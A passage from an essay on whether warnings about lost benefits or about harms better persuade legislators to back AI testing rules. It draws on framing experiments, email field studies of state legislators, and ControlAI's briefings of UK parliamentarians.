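| All politicians (154) | 41% | 80% |
| All citizens (1,557) | 36% | 71% |
| Belgian politicians (82) | 41% | 83% |
| Canadian politicians (43) | 34% | 79% |
| Israeli politicians (29) | 53% | 69% |

The wording shifted responses by 39 points among politicians and 35 among citizens, and chance could easily explain the small gap between the two. Only 29 Israeli politicians took part, too few to show whether framing works less well on them than on citizens.

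*Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2018) found that gain and loss wording also changed the choices of 440 local politicians in the US. *How politicians make decisions under risk* (Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero, 2007) concluded that framing effects don't disappear with expertise.

In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2017) gave Dutch members of parliament standard risky choices with real rewards and invented political dilemmas. The members departed from strict calculation as prospect theory predicts, though somewhat less than other people do. When a decision affected both policy and their popularity, the reference point from which politicians judged gains and losses seemed to depend more on votes than on policy.

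That finding is a problem for lost-benefits warnings, because a senator would lose votes over a cure that never arrives only if voters noticed it was missing, and they would find it hard to blame anyone for it.

All these experiments concern choices between options with different risks, so they don't show whether a message about cures persuades legislators better than one about deaths.

Sheffer and colleagues also found that politicians were more likely than citizens to stick with whatever policy the researchers presented as the status quo, and more willing to keep funding a disappointing project. Both habits could matter for AI. In one scenario, a $500 million loan programme for small businesses had returned less than the government expected, and officials wanted another $100 million to recover the rest. Among politicians, 84% voted to continue, compared with 71% of citizens. Telling politicians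 that an election was a month away and that reporters wanted an answer made no clear difference.

A government that has already spent heavily on AI might therefore be reluctant to slow it down. A preference for the status quo would also make a testing rule hard to pass, though easier to keep once it became law. Supporters may do better to present the rule as an extension of the tests already required for medicines.

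### What else the money could buy

Experts can also overlook the benefits they give up. In *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, Persson and Tinghög (2020) studied 957 people, drawn from the Swedish public and from international experts on setting priorities in health care. Participants acted as policymakers and decided whether to invest in a public health programme. Half also read that the money could fund other health programmes instead. This reminder made them six to ten percentage points less likely to invest.

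SNS's *The psychology of opportunity costs* (2021), a summary of Tinghög's research, reports the effect among both ordinary citizens and the experts on health priorities. Knowing the field evidently didn't lead the experts to think of the alternatives without being reminded of them. But these experts don't face elections, and nobody in the experiment was spending real public money.

Persson and Tinghög also tested private purchases, where they expected a similar effect but didn't find one overall. Young people became less willing to buy after a reminder, while older people became more willing. This age difference appeared only in an exploratory analysis of shopping decisions, so it is weak evidence of how older legislators would treat a bill.

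As with the DVD, the reminder in the policy experiment made people less likely to choose the option they were considering. An opponent of the testing rule could therefore point out that a new regulator's budget could fund cancer research instead. Supporters of the rule could use the same technique against proposals that favour AI companies. For example, if a government is about to let a company release an untested system, they could remind officials of the benefits that would be lost in a disaster.

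Officials might still favour testing. In the SNS summary, Tinghög argues that fear of making mistakes often drives public decisions, and that patient safety tends to take priority over everything else, with little open discussion of cost. If officials think about AI in the same way, a warning about harm would appeal to that fear more directly than a warning about lost cures. The experiment didn't test Tinghög's interpretation, though.

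### Emails to 7,300 legislators

The only large field experiment on how to approach legislators about AI measured their attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Each legislator received one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI policy that December.

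Some messages told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest, the control, only introduced the think tank. The messages also stressed either economic and technological competition, as in a story about the rivalry between the US and China, or social and ethical problems, as in a story about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

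Schiff and Schiff counted clicks on the links, registrations for the webinar and attendance. Compared with the control messages, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, according to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, their paper on the experiment. They concluded that stories and expert information worked equally well. Legislators engaged equally with the economic and ethical messages, regardless of party. Those in states with little experience of AI laws engaged more, as did those in legislatures with more staff and money.

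Policymakers also engaged more with emails about substance use research when the sender described their own experience of substance use, as Brennen (2025) reported in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*.

The economic and ethical messages roughly parallel messages about AI's benefits and its harms, and the result suggests that neither subject is much better at getting a legislator's attention. But the parallel is limited, because falling behind China is a different kind of loss from missing a cure, and a wrongful arrest is far less severe than a catastrophe that kills millions.

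### From a click to a vote

People may click for reasons other than support for regulation. A staff member may be curious, and a legislator who opposes regulation has as much reason to attend a webinar on AI policy as one who supports it. A legislator who supports testing after the webinar may never get to vote on it, or may vote with their party instead.

The percentages are also relative. Suppose, for example, that 10 in 100 offices would respond to the control message. A 34% increase would bring that to about 13. If the webinar then persuaded one of the three extra legislators to back a testing rule, the better email would gain one supporter per 100 sent.

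Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, used field experiments to study how staff briefings, cues and group discussion affect legislators' policy positions. A similar experiment could brief some legislators on lost cures and others on deaths, then compare how many in each group sponsor an AI testing bill.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) provides a baseline for legislators' views, based on answers from 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. When they had to choose, 73% chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the statement that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. The parties hardly differed, with 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans choosing the first statement. About 65% of the legislators wanted to start regulating immediately.

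Support was weaker for particular rules. Only 45% of the legislators would back a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. Formal government regulation was preferred by 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators and about 2% replied, and those legislators were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Still, their answers give little sign that legislators share the weaker concern for safety that Lundgren and Tallberg found among people with high incomes and professional jobs.

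Jacobson and colleagues also followed several bills through to a vote. In 2019, Idaho considered rules for software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first warned that the software could be racially biased, which some legislators disputed. The supporters then argued that nobody could see how the software weighed its evidence, and the bill passed unanimously.

The bill changed along with the argument for it. Its sponsors dropped the requirement to show that the software was free from bias and kept only public access to the documents behind it. Legislators may have voted for the bill because it was weaker, rather than because the new argument persuaded them. If an AI testing bill passes after its supporters start talking about cures, it will be worth checking whether they also removed requirements from it.

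### Hopes and dangers in official texts

Governments already mention AI's benefits and dangers together. In a written answer to the UK Parliament in January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan expressed optimism that AI would improve people's lives, then warned that advanced AI could lead to serious security risks. A lost-benefits warning would add that the dangers threaten the benefits, which Narayan did not say. In a March answer about preparing for a loss of control over AI, Narayan wrote that many experts take the possibility seriously.

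The White House came closer to arguing that delaying AI means losing its benefits in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. It promised new drugs and materials, and argued that AI was too important to "smother in bureaucracy" at such an early stage. But it worried most about falling behind other countries, and said little about patients who might die waiting for a cure. It also called for the government to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. These documents show which arguments governments use, but not whether the arguments change anyone's mind.

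### A statement with the word "extinction" in it

The best recent account of how legislators react to warnings about AI is *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. It describes 140 introductory briefings for UK parliamentarians and their staff up to February 2026. Leticia García Martínez, who wrote it, is a campaigner at ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence.

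ControlAI asked the policymakers to sign a short statement that opens with the warning by Nobel laureates and AI executives about the risk of extinction. It then credits specialised AI with advances in science and medicine, describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems to "secure the benefits and mitigate the risks". The statement therefore combines a warning about harm with a message worded in terms of gains, and separates useful AI from dangerous AI much as Ralston does.

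When García Martínez first showed the statement to members of parliament (MPs) and their staff, they predicted nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. But more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza counts 125 by May and reports that about 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting.

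The signatures show that talk of extinction doesn't repel every politician, but not that it helped. Everyone saw the same statement, so the sentence about medicine or the 45-minute conversation may have persuaded them instead. People who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the message, and García Martínez says that signing became easier once colleagues had signed. lgonza also declares a conflict of interest, as a member of a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

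Some reactions did resemble fatalism. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez's earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes others who doubted that governments could manage AI when they hadn't even removed videos of suicides from the internet. García Martínez now raises possible next steps earlier in the conversation. This fits research on fear appeals, which found that messages were more effective when they said the remedy works.

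The earlier account also mentions that technology companies often lobby parliamentarians about AI's benefits, and that several parliamentarians found it refreshing to hear about the risks. To them, a warning that opens with the cures AI could bring might sound like more lobbying.

A survey of 102 MPs in early 2026 suggests that safety is a good subject to raise. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) reports the MPs' views on which of six arguments against greater use of AI would most persuade MPs. Fraud and abuse came first with 31%. Unpredictable harm that might be large or irreversible came second with 29%, about two MPs fewer, and job losses had 17%. But the MPs were guessing about one another, which the MPs who saw ControlAI's statement had done badly.

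Teneo, a communications consultancy, also tested arguments for AI. MPs were most persuaded by the argument that AI would improve public services, for example by shortening waiting times in the National Health Service. In an experiment with 2,004 British adults, the same argument raised support for AI from 45% to 56%, and no other favourable argument had a measurable effect. A lost-benefits warning might therefore persuade British politicians more if it mentioned hospital waiting lists rather than the end of disease. However, the experiment measured support for AI, so opponents of testing could use the finding as easily as supporters.

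American security officials may need less persuading that the danger is real. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners and policymakers between April and July. Over half put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they found acceptable (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Most also expected AI with broadly human-level abilities within a few years. People who expect AI this capable might find a promise of cures more credible than the public does, but the survey didn't compare responses to different messages.

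### Persuading officials or voters

Campaigners can spend money on briefing officials or on persuading the voters those officials answer to. Briefings appear to be a far more efficient way to get signatures. lgonza estimates that ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians over 10,000 emails, which directly produced 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Meetings won over about half of the politicians. However, this comparison doesn't credit the emails when politicians accepted a meeting because constituents had written, and García Martínez believes that the emails made MPs take the subject more seriously.

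Most signatories also lack the power to make the rules. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reported that one signatory, Alex Sobel, had introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI, but that such bills very rarely become law. Ministers control most legislation, and they hear mainly from the industry. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

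Voters give a campaign influence that it couldn't get from briefings alone. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that US state legislators respond to local constituents and national politicians when choosing issues to pursue, and that politically engaged supporters of a party have more influence. Stevens and Willems's *Information, politicization, and reputation* examines 158 interest groups that lobbied the European Commission. Groups had more influence over its agenda when they stressed how much support they had than when they stressed expert information, although this depended on how prominent the issue was and how many groups were lobbying. García Martínez takes polls and press cuttings to meetings, and says that parliamentarians often ask to keep the articles.

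Public support doesn't automatically become law. Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, reported a poll in which the British public wanted far stricter AI rules than its government did. Politicians may not know about this gap. *Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate* describes how they can project their own preferences onto voters and so overestimate support for policies they like. A minister who is enthusiastic about AI could assume that voters are too.

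Opponents of regulation can also make politicians afraid of losing votes. García Martínez notes that technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 American midterm elections to unseat politicians they considered unhelpful to AI. If politicians mainly fear losing votes, a senator may worry more about this spending than about missing out on a cure.

Large majorities already tell pollsters they want AI tested before release. A better message about cures might add a few points to that support, but a senator who doesn't know about the majority, or doesn't expect it to vote on the issue, has little reason to care about the increase. Campaigners would probably gain more by bringing constituents who care about testing to the senator's office to ask for a particular bill.
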